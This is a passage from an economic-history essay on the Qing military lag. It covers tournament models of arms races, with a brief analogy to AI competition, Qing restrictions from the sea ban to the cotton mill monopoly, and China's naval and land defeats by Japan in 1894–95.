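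Some of the weapons that beat the Qing owed little to rivalry between states. Black notes that between 1816 and 1913 Britain fought another major European power only once, in the Crimean War. The steamship *Nemesis* was built during this period. Her engines came from an industry that had developed by supplying power to mines and mills, and her iron hull came from a commercial shipbuilder. The percussion lock began with Alexander Forsyth, a Scottish clergyman who hunted wildfowl and found that the flash of a flintlock warned the birds.

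Andrade himself says experimental ballistics played a large part in Europe's lead. Robins's ballistic pendulum depended on Newton's mechanics as well as an army that wanted better guns, and China had no equivalent of that science. A Qing emperor who felt threatened in 1800 could have bought muskets and drilled his troops harder, but no Chinese workshop could have built him a steam engine.

Hoffman accepts that war mattered less in the nineteenth century, but argues that European powers kept spending heavily in peacetime because they feared one another, and that research replaced much of the learning that had once come from battle. In his model, science and industry raised the limit on what could be discovered with a given amount of spending. This seems a reasonable way to combine the two explanations. Rivalry probably accounts for most of Europe's progress in muskets and drill before 1750,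 and industry for much of what made the *Nemesis* possible. If so, the Qing lag in arms had become partly a result of the economic lag, which had other causes.

### Arms races and rules

The tournament model supports part of what Andreessen and Trump have argued about AI. If the prize is large and rivals are well matched, they will spend heavily and the technology will improve quickly. A competitor who slows down alone is also worse off. In the example with two equal rulers, a ruler who alone cuts his force from 25 units to 12.5 reduces his chance of winning from a half to a third and his expected gain from 15 to about 11, even after counting the money he saves.

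But if both rulers make the same cut, each still wins half the time and his expected gain rises to 27.5. Most of the spending in a tournament cancels out, so rivals who could trust each other to hold back would all be richer. They would also learn less about weapons, which matters if a third power could threaten them. The model therefore supports agreed limits as much as racing, and the choice between them depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

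Whether safety rules slow a technology down is a separate question. Neither Andrade nor Hoffman argues that rules held back Chinese guns. In their accounts, the court did not want better weapons enough to pay for them, and it might have behaved the same way without any restrictions. Even if competition speeds up innovation, someone who claims that a particular rule slows it still has to show that the rule reduces or wastes competitors' effort.

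British gun-making is a small example of regulation that caused no obvious military lag. In 1813, while Britain was at war with Napoleon, Parliament made it an offence to sell a gun barrel in England that had not passed a test firing with an extra-heavy charge, because weak barrels burst and maimed their users. British gun-makers had worked under this rule for more than twenty-five years by the time of the Opium War, and the Qing, who had no equivalent rule, had fallen behind them. The test was cheap and quick, so this example is only weak evidence about the effects of expensive tests.

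## What the Qing state banned or restricted, and with what effect

The Qing also had gun laws, but they regulated who could own a gun rather than whether its barrel might burst. How closely Qing restrictions resemble modern safety rules, and how much harm they did, depends on what each one covered, why the court imposed it and whether people obeyed it.

### The sea ban and the opening of 1684

The Ming court enforced its ban on private overseas trade poorly, and smugglers did a thriving business for much of the sixteenth century.

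The Qing sea ban was shorter and much harsher than the Ming one. From 1661 the army forced people off the south-eastern coast to deprive Zheng Chenggong's forces on Taiwan of food, timber and recruits. Soldiers burned villages and killed people who sneaked back to fish or make salt. The state enforced this ban more thoroughly than most of its other restrictions, probably because it used soldiers instead of magistrates. Even so, Zheng's family went on trading with Japan, and the ban helped them by removing their competitors.

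The ban lost its purpose when the Qing captured Taiwan in 1683. The next year the Kangxi emperor allowed private merchants to sail abroad and set up customs offices in four coastal provinces to tax them. Gang Zhao, in *The Qing Opening to the Ocean*, treats this as a deliberate policy of openness that lasted until 1757. Earlier rules had tied legal foreign trade to diplomatic missions bringing tribute to the emperor, and Kangxi separated the two. Angela Schottenhammer (2010), in *Characteristics of Qing China's Maritime Trade Politics*, also calls early Qing policy "open". She notes that the Manchus had a long tradition of trade in north-east Asia, though they cared more about land than sea.

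Merchants responded quickly. About two dozen Chinese ships reached Nagasaki in 1684 and nearly 200 in 1688, after which the Japanese government capped the number at 70 a year.

Some limits remained. Rules of 1703 limited merchant ships to two masts, a beam of about 18 feet and a crew of 28, presumably to keep private fleets from threatening the navy. Much larger Chinese ships were soon sailing to South-East Asia, so the limits cannot have held for long. In 1717 Kangxi banned voyages to South-East Asia because he feared that Chinese settlers there would help rebels. His successor lifted the ban in 1727, after officials in Fujian complained that people on the coast could not make a living without the trade. Chinese merchants could therefore legally trade overseas for most of the period when the Yangzi Delta was losing its lead over Britain.

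### The Canton system

In the 1750s British ships began calling at Ningbo, which was closer than Guangzhou to the regions that produced tea and silk. The Qianlong emperor did not want another settlement like Portuguese Macau, in the south, so close to his richest provinces. He raised the duties at Ningbo, and when the ships kept coming he confined European trade to Guangzhou.

In 1759 the East India Company sent James Flint, one of very few Englishmen who knew Chinese, north with a petition against the system. The court imprisoned him for three years and executed a Chinese man accused of helping him write it. New rules then barred foreigners from spending the winter in Guangzhou, restricted their borrowing and lending, and required them to deal with a small group of licensed merchants who answered for their behaviour.

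Officials could easily enforce these rules because they had only one port and a few dozen ships a year to watch, but the trade still grew. When Britain cut its tax on tea from 119% to 12.5% in 1784, its legal tea imports roughly doubled within a year. British taxes seem to have affected the size of this trade more than the Canton system did.

The damage to the exchange of knowledge was probably more serious. Teaching a foreigner Chinese became dangerous after 1759, and Macartney had to recruit interpreters for his embassy from Chinese priests at a Catholic college in Naples. A British engineer would have had trouble finding anyone in Guangzhou to explain a machine to. But few engineers seem to have tried, and Chinese merchants, who were free to visit Manila and Batavia, brought little European machinery home. The Treaty of Nanking ended the system in 1842.

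### Guns and mines

Qing law barred civilians from owning cannon. Hunters and people in remote places could apply to the magistrate for permission to own a musket, and the maker had to engrave the owner's name on it. This looks much like a modern gun licence. The motive was mainly fear of rebellion. In 1777 a governor-general proposed testing candidates in the military examinations on muskets instead of bows. The Qianlong emperor refused, saying that rebels in Shandong three years earlier had been easier to defeat because they did not know how to use guns.

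The refusal is good evidence for the restriction view, because in Britain private customers, including hunters like Forsyth, helped to improve guns. Chinese hunters had a harder time buying guns, and Chinese gun-makers had less reason to compete. But the limits applied only to civilians, and the court could have improved the army's muskets at any time.

Officials also distrusted mines because they attracted crowds of single men far from home. The Yongzheng emperor turned down many requests to open them. Policy then loosened, and in 1740 the court let people dig coal in any province if the pits stayed clear of city walls, imperial tombs, river dikes and main roads. In Yunnan, in the south-west, government loans helped copper miners produce more than 6,000 tonnes a year by mid-century. Local officials could still refuse or shut a mine, and nobody knows how many they stopped. But the law gave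 coal miners considerable freedom from 1740, and it did not cause the distance between the northern coalfields and the Delta.

### Christianity and European science

The Jesuits, a Catholic order, reached China in 1582 and soon found that educated Chinese men cared more about the Jesuits' astronomy than their religion. By 1700 they had translated more than 130 European scientific works into Chinese. The Kangxi emperor formally tolerated Christianity in 1692. Then successive popes ruled that Chinese Catholics must give up the rites honouring their ancestors, and no emperor could accept a foreign ruler's authority over this. In the winter of 1723–24 the Yongzheng emperor banned Christianity and began to expel the missionaries.

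The economist Chicheng Ma (2021), in *Knowledge Diffusion and Intellectual Change*, measured what the Jesuits contributed by counting the scientific books that Chinese scholars wrote in each of 254 prefectures. He used the biographies of 433 missionaries to work out where each one lived. Some taught science and others only preached, so he could separate the effect of the science from the effect of the mission by comparing prefectures that had a Jesuit scientist with those that had only priests.

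The number of scientific works increased about four times as much in places with Jesuit scientists, and the increase was larger where there were more of them or they stayed longer. The effect shrank after the expulsion. Ma concludes that Chinese scholars were interested in science, and that the stagnation may have had more to do with the closed policy of the Ming and Qing. This is some of the best evidence that a Qing ban held back knowledge.

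The study has weaknesses. The Jesuits may have sent their scientists to places where scholars were already curious, and the comparison with priests only partly addresses this. The pope also reduced the flow of knowledge by dissolving the order in 1773. And the Jesuits might not have brought the newest science anyway. The Church restricted the teaching that the Earth moves, so for a long time they taught the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth.

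The ban on Christianity was also looser in practice than on paper. Perhaps 200,000 Chinese Catholics went on worshipping quietly, and the court kept useful missionaries in Beijing. During the Second Jinchuan War in the 1770s, Qianlong sent one of them, Felix da Rocha, to the front to help with the artillery, so the ban did not stop the emperor from getting European advice on guns.

Ma himself doubts that the science would have made China richer. Scholars used it to correct the calendar, draw maps and serve the government in other ways, because official posts still offered the best career. After toleration returned in the 1840s, Protestant missionaries brought a second wave of European science. According to Schemmel, in *Transmission of Knowledge From Europe to China*, Chinese learning absorbed it only after decades of intellectual and political struggle.

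### Persecuted writers and banned books

Many Chinese scholars regarded their Manchu rulers as barbarians, and from 1661 the emperors prosecuted men for what they wrote. The Qianlong emperor had the dictionary-maker Wang Xihou arrested with 21 members of his family, partly because he had printed the names of Confucius and earlier Qing emperors in full. Informers could denounce neighbours anonymously, and nobody could be sure what counted as a crime.

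*The Literary Inquisition* (Koyama and Xue, 2015) identifies 88 such cases between 1661 and 1788. Koyama and Xue compared the change in how many examination graduates from each victim's home province became officials after the case with the change in other provinces over the same years. In their sample, a persecution was associated with about 3.5 fewer officials per decade, where the average province supplied about six. Their other estimates range from 1.8 to 4.4 fewer. They also found that literacy among people born around 1900 was 2.25 to 4 percentage points lower in the affected prefectures, perhaps because failed candidates and retired officials had run many of the local schools.

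Xue and Koyama (2019) replaced this paper with *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, which links persecution to a 38% fall in the number of local charities. They interpret the fall as a loss of trust between neighbours.

The effect of this policy on technology is unclear. If Justin Yifu Lin is right that the examinations drew clever men away from science, frightening them out of the examinations might have helped technology. Koyama and Xue accept that some of these men may have gone into trade, but could not measure how many. The drop in literacy suggests that the harm was larger than any benefit.

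The largest campaign against books ran from 1772 to 1783, while some 3,800 scholars compiled a huge imperial library. Officials collected books from families across the country, and the court banned about 3,100 titles. Bai, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, measured the effects using 161,007 titles in 50 subjects, published between the 1660s and the 1940s. The court restricted history, religion, official documents and military strategy most heavily. The number of new and reprinted titles in a subject fell by 18% over the next seven decades for each standard deviation increase in its share of banned books.

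Most of the missing books were harmless. Publishers moved away from riskier subjects, and even works that bore little resemblance to the banned titles became rarer. Natural science, about 11% of all titles, followed the same pattern. The recovery began in the 1840s in the ports that foreigners had forced open and in other places on the coast and the Yangzi, where the government was losing control.

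The 18% measures the gap between subjects, not the total loss. If publishers issued 100 history books and 100 poetry books a decade before the bans, and 82 and 100 afterwards, China lost 18 books. If nervous authors switched to poetry, and the figures became 91 and 111, the gap would be the same but China would have lost none. The actual loss was probably between these two cases, since the number of publishers in the censored subjects also fell.

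### Opium

The Qing state banned opium to prevent harm to users, which makes the ban the closest Qing equivalent to safety regulation. Yongzheng forbade the sale of opium for smoking in 1729, and his successors banned imports around 1800 and smoking in 1813. By the 1830s the court was at least as worried about silver leaving the country as about the harm to users.

Smugglers defeated the opium ban by bribing officials. Opium imports grew from roughly 4,000 chests a year in 1800 to about 40,000 in the late 1830s. In 1839 Lin Zexu showed that a determined official could enforce the law, at least in one city, when he seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests. In 1858, during the second war with Britain, the Qing legalised the trade and taxed it. A new campaign from 1906 greatly reduced opium growing and smoking, with Britain agreeing to cut exports from India.

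Lin Zexu's enforcement of the opium ban, a safety rule, led to a war that exposed China's existing weakness. There is little reason to think China would have industrialised faster with more opium. The lesson may be that a government needs military strength, or its trading partners' agreement, to enforce a rule against their merchants.

### Railways and telegraphs

Proponents of the restriction view favour the Wusong Railway as their industrial example. The British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. bought land between Shanghai and the river port of Wusong, saying it wanted to build a road, and laid a light railway without the government's permission. Trains started running in 1876. In August one killed a man, and service stopped for some months. After negotiations with British diplomats, the government agreed to buy the line. It made the final payment in October 1877 and closed the railway, and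 workers then took up the track.

The governor-general who ordered this, Shen Baozhen, was a reformer who had run the Fuzhou Shipyard. He wanted the rails sent to Taiwan for a new line there. According to the historian Hsien-chun Wang's *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015), the project failed because the government never found the money to rebuild the line. The rails rusted in Taiwan. Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads* puts more weight on worries about the railway's political and economic effects, and on the court's wish to undo something foreigners had built without its full consent.

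The two accounts are compatible. Shen removed the railway from Wusong because of objections to a foreign line, and lack of money kept anyone from running trains on it afterwards. A Chinese government that valued railways more might have kept the line and run it itself, so the case counts as evidence for the restriction view as well as the weak-state view.

The court kept refusing other railways for about a decade. Critics warned that an invader could use them to reach Beijing, and that they would ruin boatmen and carters and disturb graves. In 1881 a mining company at Kaiping opened a short line for coal after promising to pull the wagons with mules, but it soon used a locomotive. The court accepted railways in principle in 1889, when Japan already had far more track.

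This delay may have led to many deaths. Between 1876 and 1879 a drought in northern China caused a famine that killed around ten million people, and relief grain piled up on the roads because carts and pack animals could not get it over the mountains. A trunk railway started in the 1860s, when foreigners first proposed one, might have helped, but the Wusong line was hundreds of miles away and would have made no difference.

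The telegraph was delayed for a shorter time, about sixteen years. In 1865 a British merchant put up a line from Shanghai to Wusong, and the local authorities had villagers pull the poles down. The Danish-owned Great Northern company laid a cable from Hong Kong in 1871 and brought it ashore without permission. Erik Baark's history of the Chinese telegraph, *Lightning Wires* (1997), describes how officials went from resisting the telegraph to building their own network. They did not want foreigners to control messages inside China, but during the Japanese expedition to Taiwan in 1874 and a dispute with Russia in 1880 they realized how badly they needed news. The Qing opened their own line from Tianjin to Shanghai at the end of 1881, then built quickly, and lines reached almost every province by the middle of the 1890s.

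### Silk and cotton mills

In 1873 the merchant Chen Qiyuan, who had learned new silk-reeling methods in Vietnam, opened the first steam silk mill in southern China. Steam boiled the water that loosened the cocoons, and women turned the reels with their feet. *近代珠三角缫丝业技术变革与社会变迁* (2015) reports that, by Chen's own count, a woman could tend sixty threads with his machinery instead of ten. Foreign firms in Guangzhou paid about 50% more for the silk because it was cleaner and more even.

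Debin Ma (2004) notes in *Why Japan, Not China, Was the First to Develop in East Asia* that raw silk was the leading export of both China and Japan between 1850 and 1930.

In 1881 cocoons were scarce, and the handloom weavers of Nanhai, Chen's home county, could not get enough thread. The biography *Chen Qiyuan* describes the riot that followed as a fight over the weavers' livelihood. The magistrate put down the riot and then ordered the steam mills to close, arguing that they enriched a few owners and took work from many. Chen moved his business to Macau for a time.

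The losers from an invention organised and won, as Joel Mokyr's theory predicts, but their victory was brief. Export records list no factory silk from Guangdong for 1881–82 but about 76 tonnes for the following year. The Pearl River Delta had 75 steam mills by 1894 and 202 by 1926. Machine reeling spread more slowly in the lower Yangzi, where the magistrate of Nanhai had no authority.

Most of the reelers in the mills were women, which also counts against the idea that custom, with official support, prevented China from having factories by keeping women working at home.

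Cotton suffered more. In 1882 Li Hongzhang, the most powerful of the Self-Strengthening officials, obtained a ten-year monopoly for a planned cotton mill in Shanghai. Other Chinese investors could buy shares in it but could not open their own mills. The company lost money, changed managers, and did not start production until 1890. The mill burned down in 1893. Meanwhile, imports of machine-made yarn, mostly from British India, grew more than tenfold in twenty years. Wang explains in *The Establishment of the Modern Cotton Textile Industry* that India and Japan had set up mills with Western technology before China did.

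Li's monopoly kept foreigners out too. In 1882, Chinese officials stopped an American merchant from opening a yarn mill in Shanghai. They held that the treaties allowed foreigners to trade in the open ports but not to manufacture there. They tolerated foreign repair yards and a few silk mills but resisted big factories. Japan ended the bar by writing a right to manufacture into the peace treaty of 1895, and other powers gained the same right automatically. Within a few years, four large foreign cotton mills were working in Shanghai. Chinese investors opened new mills as well, so ending the restriction had a visible effect.

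### What the restrictions were for

The table gives each restriction's main motive. Many had more than one, and a different historian might move two or three of them.

| Restriction | In force | Main motive | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing of the coast | 1661–83 | Political control | Harsh |
| Ban on voyages to South-East Asia | 1717–27 | Political control | Partial |
| Canton system | 1757–1842 | Political control | Firm, except on smuggling |
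| Limits on civilian guns | Most of the dynasty | Political control | Uneven |
| Limits on mining | Most of the dynasty, looser from 1740 | Political control | Uneven |
| Ban on Christianity | 1724 to the 1840s | Political control | Firm on missionaries, weak on converts |
| Persecution of writers and book bans | 1661–1788 | Political control | Harsh and unpredictable |
| Ban on opium | 1729–1858 | Health, later also silver | Weak until 1839 |
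| Refusal of railways | 1860s to 1889 | Sovereignty | Firm |
| Refusal of overland telegraphs | 1860s to 1881 | Sovereignty | Mostly firm |
| Closing of the Nanhai silk mills | 1881 | Livelihoods | Brief |
| Cotton mill monopoly | 1882–93 | Protection of a favoured firm | Firm |
| Bar on foreign factories | Until 1895 | Sovereignty | Firm on large mills |

Seven of the thirteen restrictions protected the dynasty from its subjects, and three protected the country's independence from foreigners. Only the opium ban was mainly meant to prevent physical harm, and it was a drug prohibition with no bearing on industry. The gun licences and the rule that kept coal pits away from dikes resemble safety regulation in form. None of the thirteen required anyone to test a new technology before using it. The fatal accident at Wusong could have led to rules about fences and crossings, as accidents did in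 Britain, but the government bought the railway and removed it.

The motive for restricting a technology affects whether a safer version would be acceptable. A regulator who fears accidents can accept one, but a ruler who fears his subjects or foreign powers wants to keep the technology out.

### How much of the lag the restrictions explain

The railway, silk and cotton cases are the clearest examples of the Qing stopping a useful technology. All date from after 1860, when the income gap already existed, so they could have helped to sustain it but not caused it.

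Cotton gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. China imported about 19 million taels' worth of yarn in 1890. Zhang Zhongli put national income in the 1880s at about 2.8 billion taels. If the monopoly had never existed and Chinese mills had spun all of that yarn, they would have added at most 0.7% to national income, and less after paying for the raw cotton. This estimate leaves out what mechanics and managers would have learned in the mills, which could have mattered more in the long run.

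Railways could have mattered more. Robert Fogel estimated that doing without them would have reduced US output in 1890 by less than 5%, because canals and rivers could have carried much of the freight. For Mexico, which had few navigable rivers, John Coatsworth estimated a loss of a quarter or more in 1910. Southern China had waterways and was closer to the American case, while the dry north was closer to the Mexican one. On Maddison's figures, Chinese output per head in 1913 was 16% of western Europe's. Adding 5% would have raised it to 16.8%, and adding a quarter would have raised it to 20%. Even the larger gain would have left most of the gap, and it would have been possible only if the government or private investors could have paid for the lines.

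The loss of knowledge is harder to measure and may have been larger. The ban on Christianity came early enough to matter, and the book bans deepened its effects. Russia's experience suggests what China might have gained from a more open policy. In the same winter that Yongzheng banned Christianity, Peter the Great approved an academy of sciences in St Petersburg, which recruited scholars from across Europe. Russia stayed poor, but its army remained a match for its European rivals for most of the next century. This is only one comparison, and Russia also had those rivals next door to learn from, but it suggests that the restrictions on knowledge explain more of China's military lag than of its economic one. China's gunners in 1840 knew nothing of the ballistics that Robins had published a century earlier, and a court that had kept up its contacts with European science would probably have heard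 of his work.

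## Why China lost to Japan in 1895 despite thirty years of modern arms

Bans on trade, books and missionaries may help explain why Chinese gunnery was out of date in 1840, but they don't explain China's defeat by Japan in 1894–95 well. By then, Qing officials had been buying and building modern weapons for more than thirty years under the Self-Strengthening Movement. If restriction was the main cause of the military lag, the movement should have closed most of it. China still lost, even though the movement had closed much of the gap in equipment.

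### Arsenals, shipyards and schools

In 1865 Li Hongzhang, who had helped defeat the Taiping rebels, took over an American firm's machine shop and shipyard in Shanghai and turned them into the Jiangnan Arsenal. He kept eight of the firm's machinists and about 600 of its workers. The arsenal began with 250,000 taels, mostly from customs duties. By the middle of 1867 its workers were making 15 muskets and 100 shells a day, and between 1868 and 1876 they built eleven ships, including the engines.

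Elman (2004), in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, reports that Jiangnan was ahead of Yokosuka, Japan's leading naval dockyard, in the 1870s. Jiangnan's largest warship, finished in 1872, had 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns. Yokosuka's largest wooden warships, built only in 1887–88, had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns. Jiangnan was less successful with rifles. By the end of 1873 it had made 4,200 copies of the American Remington, which cost more and worked less well than imported ones.

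Zuo Zongtang, another general from the Taiping war, founded the Fuzhou Shipyard in 1866 with French engineers. It employed up to 3,000 people and launched fifteen ships between 1869 and early 1874, but its designs were conservative. According to The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'*, the original contract called for ships of 150 horsepower when the best European ships had 750.

The yard also ran a school, which taught shipbuilding in French and navigation in English. The shipbuilding course was hard, and only 39 of its first 105 students were still there at the end of 1873. In 1877 the yard sent 26 students to Europe, some of them to the Royal Naval College at Greenwich.

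By the middle of 1879, translators at the Jiangnan arsenal had published 98 Western works on subjects such as mathematics, mining and naval science, and had sold 31,111 copies. A book on the guns of the German firm Krupp sold 904 copies in eight years, few for so large a country. Some of the keenest readers were Japanese. A Japanese diplomat bought twelve of the arsenal's titles in 1872, and Japanese scholars replaced their Dutch-derived word for chemistry with the Chinese one.

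In 1872 Li founded the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company to compete with foreign shipping lines. Merchants ran it under official supervision, and the government lent it 2.15 million taels without interest. By 1876 it was the largest shipping firm in China. The Japanese historian Miyazaki Ichisada pointed out that it declined only after 1909, when it passed into private hands. The company fits poorly with David Landes's picture of officials ruining every business they touched, although Li's cotton monopoly does fit it.

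### The destruction of the Fuzhou fleet

By 1884 the Qing had more than fifty modern warships, over half of them built in Chinese yards. They belonged to four fleets, based in the north and at Shanghai, Fuzhou and Guangzhou, and each depended on different officials. That year China and France were fighting an undeclared war over Vietnam. A French squadron sailed past the Min River forts, which did not fire, and anchored close to the Fuzhou fleet.

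On 23 August the eight French ships attacked the eleven Chinese ones, all of which were wooden and at least nine years old. Elman writes that the French destroyed almost the whole fleet within fifteen minutes. The China Project puts the losses at nine ships and about 3,000 lives, and reports severe damage to the shipyard.

Officials at Fuzhou had repeatedly asked the other fleets for help. Li Hongzhang, who controlled the northern fleet, sent two ships and then recalled them, saying he needed them against Japan in Korea. The Guangzhou fleet stayed out on the grounds that this was a local dispute. Chinese troops later won a battle on land, and the war ended without a clear victor.

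John Rawlinson, a historian of the late Qing navy, concluded that France's technological lead over China was smaller than Britain's had been in the Opium War. He blamed China's defeat by France on regional divisions and poorly trained officers. The Chinese ships' wooden hulls were also a weakness, but even a much better fleet might not have survived a surprise attack from ships anchored beside it.

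### Predictions of a Chinese victory

After 1885 most of the money went to Li's northern force, the Beiyang Fleet. Its two German-built ironclads, the *Dingyuan* and the *Zhenyuan*, were larger and better armoured than any Japanese ship. The fleet visited Japanese ports several times to demonstrate this. In 1886 its sailors fought with the police in Nagasaki, and in 1890 a former president of Tokyo University toured the flagship and was impressed by its guns and armour.

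On paper, China seemed the stronger naval power when war broke out over Korea in July 1894. Japan had 32 warships and 23 torpedo boats. China's four fleets had about 65 large ships and 43 torpedo boats, and the Beiyang Fleet alone was roughly equal to the whole Japanese navy. The foreign press generally expected China to win, even after reports of its first losses. *The Reform of Military Education in Late Ch'ing China, 1842-1895* (Smith 1978) found that most Westerners thought China had the advantage.

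The leaders on each side were less sure of the outcome than the newspapers were. *Testing the Self-Strengthening* (Fung, 1996) cites a dispatch in which Li told the British minister he could crush the Japanese, but Li made excuses about his ships once the fighting started. The Japanese emperor refused to announce the war at the imperial shrines until he had news of the first victories.

Observers who compared the two fleets by number of ships missed how fast naval technology was changing. Jamison (2025), in *The Importance of the Battle of the Yalu*, notes that most of the Chinese ships dated from 1882–87 and most of the Japanese ones from after 1890. The Japanese parliament funded a steady naval build-up while the Qing court repeatedly cut its naval budget. China had therefore stopped renewing its fleet at about the time Japan began building in earnest.

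### The battle of the Yalu

The two fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September 1894, after the Chinese had escorted troops there. Admiral Ding Ruchang advanced with his ships side by side and the two ironclads in the centre. The Japanese admiral, Itō Sukeyuki, approached in a column and sent his fastest cruisers round the weak right end of the Chinese line, where two old ships soon caught fire. Two Chinese captains fled early in the battle, and one ran his ship onto a reef that night. The rest of the Chinese formation broke up, and Itō's two squadrons fired on it from both sides until the late afternoon.

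Philo McGiffin, an American officer wounded while helping to command the *Zhenyuan*, described the fighting in *The Battle of the Yalu*, published in The Century Illustrated Monthly Magazine. The ship and gun figures in this table are mainly his, and he gave some of them from memory.

| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | 12 (2 fled early, 2 arrived late) | 12 |
| Largest ships | 2 ironclads of about 7,400 tons | 3 cruisers of about 4,300 tons |
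| Thickest armour on the largest ships' sides | 14 inches | None |
| Fastest ship | 18 knots | 23 knots |
| Larger quick-firing guns | 3 | Dozens |
| Shots that hit, according to Elman | About 10% | About 15% |
| Shots that hit, according to McGiffin | Perhaps 20% | About 12% |
| Ships lost | 4 in the battle, 1 on the reef | None |

The two sets of hit rates differ on which side shot better. Elman's figure for China is based on counts of 10 hits from 197 shots by the heaviest guns and 58 from 482 by the smaller ones. McGiffin left out the lightest guns, and he was defending sailors he had fought beside. The counts are probably the better evidence, though nobody could keep an exact tally through the smoke.

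Japan's quick-firing guns mattered more than this disagreement. Jamison estimates that they could fire five times a minute in combat. If an older gun fired once a minute, then at McGiffin's hit rates, which favour China, it would score 12 hits an hour (60 × 0.20) and the quick-firer 36 (300 × 0.12). Elman reports that the Chinese ships could fire a heavier single salvo, but the Japanese quick-firers could fire three times the weight of metal in a sustained exchange.

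Not all Japanese equipment was better. Each of Itō's three largest guns fired about one shot an hour, according to History of War's *Naval Battle of the Yalu River, 17 September 1894*. McGiffin found that no Japanese shot had gone more than four inches into the ironclads' thick armour. Both ironclads survived, although shells and fire wrecked much of what was above deck.

The Chinese ships also ran short of ammunition. By late afternoon the *Zhenyuan* had fired all 148 of its six-inch rounds and had only about 25 solid steel shots, and no explosive shells, left for its big guns. Only about half of the heavy projectiles China fired that day were explosive. When the old Japanese ship *Hiei* passed between the two ironclads, they fired into it at point-blank range. One solid shot went through it from end to end, but the *Hiei* stayed afloat. McGiffin thought explosive shells would have destroyed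 it.

China's foreign office had ordered Ding not to sail east of a line from the Shandong peninsula to the mouth of the Yalu, so he had little freedom to choose where he fought, while Itō could seek a battle when it suited him. During the fighting, shells and fire destroyed most of the ropes the Chinese used for signal flags, which made it harder to keep the fleet together.

After repairs at Port Arthur, the surviving ships sheltered at Weihaiwei, a fortified harbour in Shandong. In February 1895 Japanese troops attacked Weihaiwei by land while torpedo boats attacked the harbour, and together they destroyed or captured the rest of the fleet. Smith describes the Chinese sailors there as completely demoralised and even mutinous. Ding killed himself. Two months later Li signed a peace treaty in Japan.

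### Well-armed soldiers who could not shoot

China's defeats on land did more than those at sea to force a quick peace, because they opened the way to Beijing. Chinese armies lost at Pyongyang in September 1894, Port Arthur in November and Weihaiwei in February 1895. Fung's study tests the common explanation that they lost because they were badly armed.

Fung found that the Chinese troops' weapons were about as good as the Japanese ones. The British consul at Niuzhuang, a harsh critic of the Chinese army, admitted that some of its troops were well equipped, and a Japanese soldier's diary recorded engagements in which the Chinese had the better weapons. The troops at Pyongyang were rumoured to have ammunition that did not fit their guns, but Fung doubts this was a large problem, because they kept up heavy fire during the battle.

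Fung attributes the defeats to two other causes. Japanese officers and soldiers were better trained, and Chinese soldiers shot badly even with good rifles. Japan also had more men at the main battles. On 22 September one newspaper estimated that China had 30,000 to 40,000 men at Pyongyang, but a week later it admitted that the real number was much smaller.

Although China had ten times Japan's population, its forces could be outnumbered because its best troops belonged to provincial armies. Fung considers it a myth that the court could have mobilised the whole country. China had more men in some battles, but many were raw recruits or belonged to old units that the reforms had never reached.

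The reformed units often fought well, which supports Fung's emphasis on training. A battalion under Nie Shicheng fought well early in the war, and Smith notes that foreign observers praised Zhang Gaoyuan's troops for their discipline and effective weapons. But most Chinese field commanders and middle-ranking officers had not attended either of the country's two military academies, and Smith thinks poor leadership made every other problem worse.

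### Four fleets and one budget

Rawlinson argues that China lost because it never had a national navy. In his account, weak central institutions and strong regional loyalties produced several competing squadrons. After the disaster at Fuzhou, the court created a Navy Board to unify them, but the board ended up competing with Li for money. In 1894 the southern fleet mostly stayed out of the war, which Elman interprets as revenge for Li's failure to help Fuzhou ten years earlier. *Dilemmas, Dilemmas* (Jamison 2026) traces the rivalry to the Taiping war, when provincial armies saved the dynasty because their soldiers were loyal to one another and to their home region.

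David Pong, the historian of the Fuzhou Shipyard, puts more weight on public finance. The yard was supposed to receive 600,000 taels a year from the Fujian customs. After 1880 the full sum stopped arriving regularly, and by 1895 the yard was getting less than 200,000. The traditional budget also made no allowance for inflation or new machinery, so the managers could not plan far ahead. The yard had launched fifteen ships in under five years by early 1874, but it completed only nineteen in the next 23 years.

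The two explanations fit together, because a government that left provinces to pay for their own ships could hardly expect them to risk those ships for someone else. Pong's explanation better accounts for why shipbuilding slowed in peacetime, and Rawlinson's for why a country with about 65 large warships fought with a dozen.

Money was also short because China, unlike Japan, had to defend a land frontier as well as a coast. In 1874 Japan sent an expedition to Taiwan while much of Xinjiang, in the far west, was in revolt. Li wanted to spend on the coast and Zuo on Xinjiang, and the court backed Zuo, who reconquered the region. The court cut the budget for the northern and southern fleets to four million taels, and for several years the arsenals mainly made ammunition for Zuo's army.

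Pong suggests fighting Japan over Taiwan in 1874 would have won the navy more support at court. China had 21 steamers of around 1,000 tons, and the Japanese expedition had three ships. Shen Baozhen, then director of the Fuzhou Shipyard, agreed to pay Japan off, partly because he wrongly believed Japan had two ironclads.

### Corruption and the Summer Palace

The oldest explanation of the defeat is theft, and in the popular version the Empress Dowager Cixi spent the navy's money on rebuilding the Summer Palace outside Beijing. Jamison accepts that officials diverted naval funds to pet projects from the late 1880s. Elman thinks the palace neither drained the treasury nor left the navy with nothing, although a shortage of funds did limit Li's plans.

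The evidence on ammunition is stronger. Elman reports that some Chinese shells came from the black market and contained cement instead of explosive. One of these hit the Japanese flagship, the *Matsushima*, and two more passed through another ship. McGiffin's ironclad also hit the *Matsushima*, with a live shell carrying nearly ninety pounds of powder. It set off charges that the Japanese gunners had piled on deck, killing 49 men at once. Both shells hit the ship on the same afternoon, unless one of the accounts is mistaken.

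McGiffin blamed the ammunition shortage on officials in Tianjin, where Li had his headquarters, and wrote that another year at sea would not have improved it. He was an embittered witness, but the number of solid shots the Chinese fired supports his account. Another foreign observer claimed that Chinese crews were at half strength while their captains drew pay for full ones. That claim is harder to check, and it fits poorly with McGiffin's description of crowded decks and constant drill.

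### Whether Self-Strengthening failed

Elman argues that the textbook view of the Self-Strengthening Movement as bound to fail dates from after 1895. Until the 1880s, he writes, Europeans and Japanese generally thought the Jiangnan Arsenal and the Fuzhou shipyard more advanced than Japan's Yokosuka dockyard. After the war, people in China and Japan came to believe that Japan had been ahead since the 1860s. Chiculture, an educational website in Hong Kong, still teaches that the movement's guiding principle, to keep Chinese learning as the substance and use Western learning for practical purposes, was fundamentally flawed.

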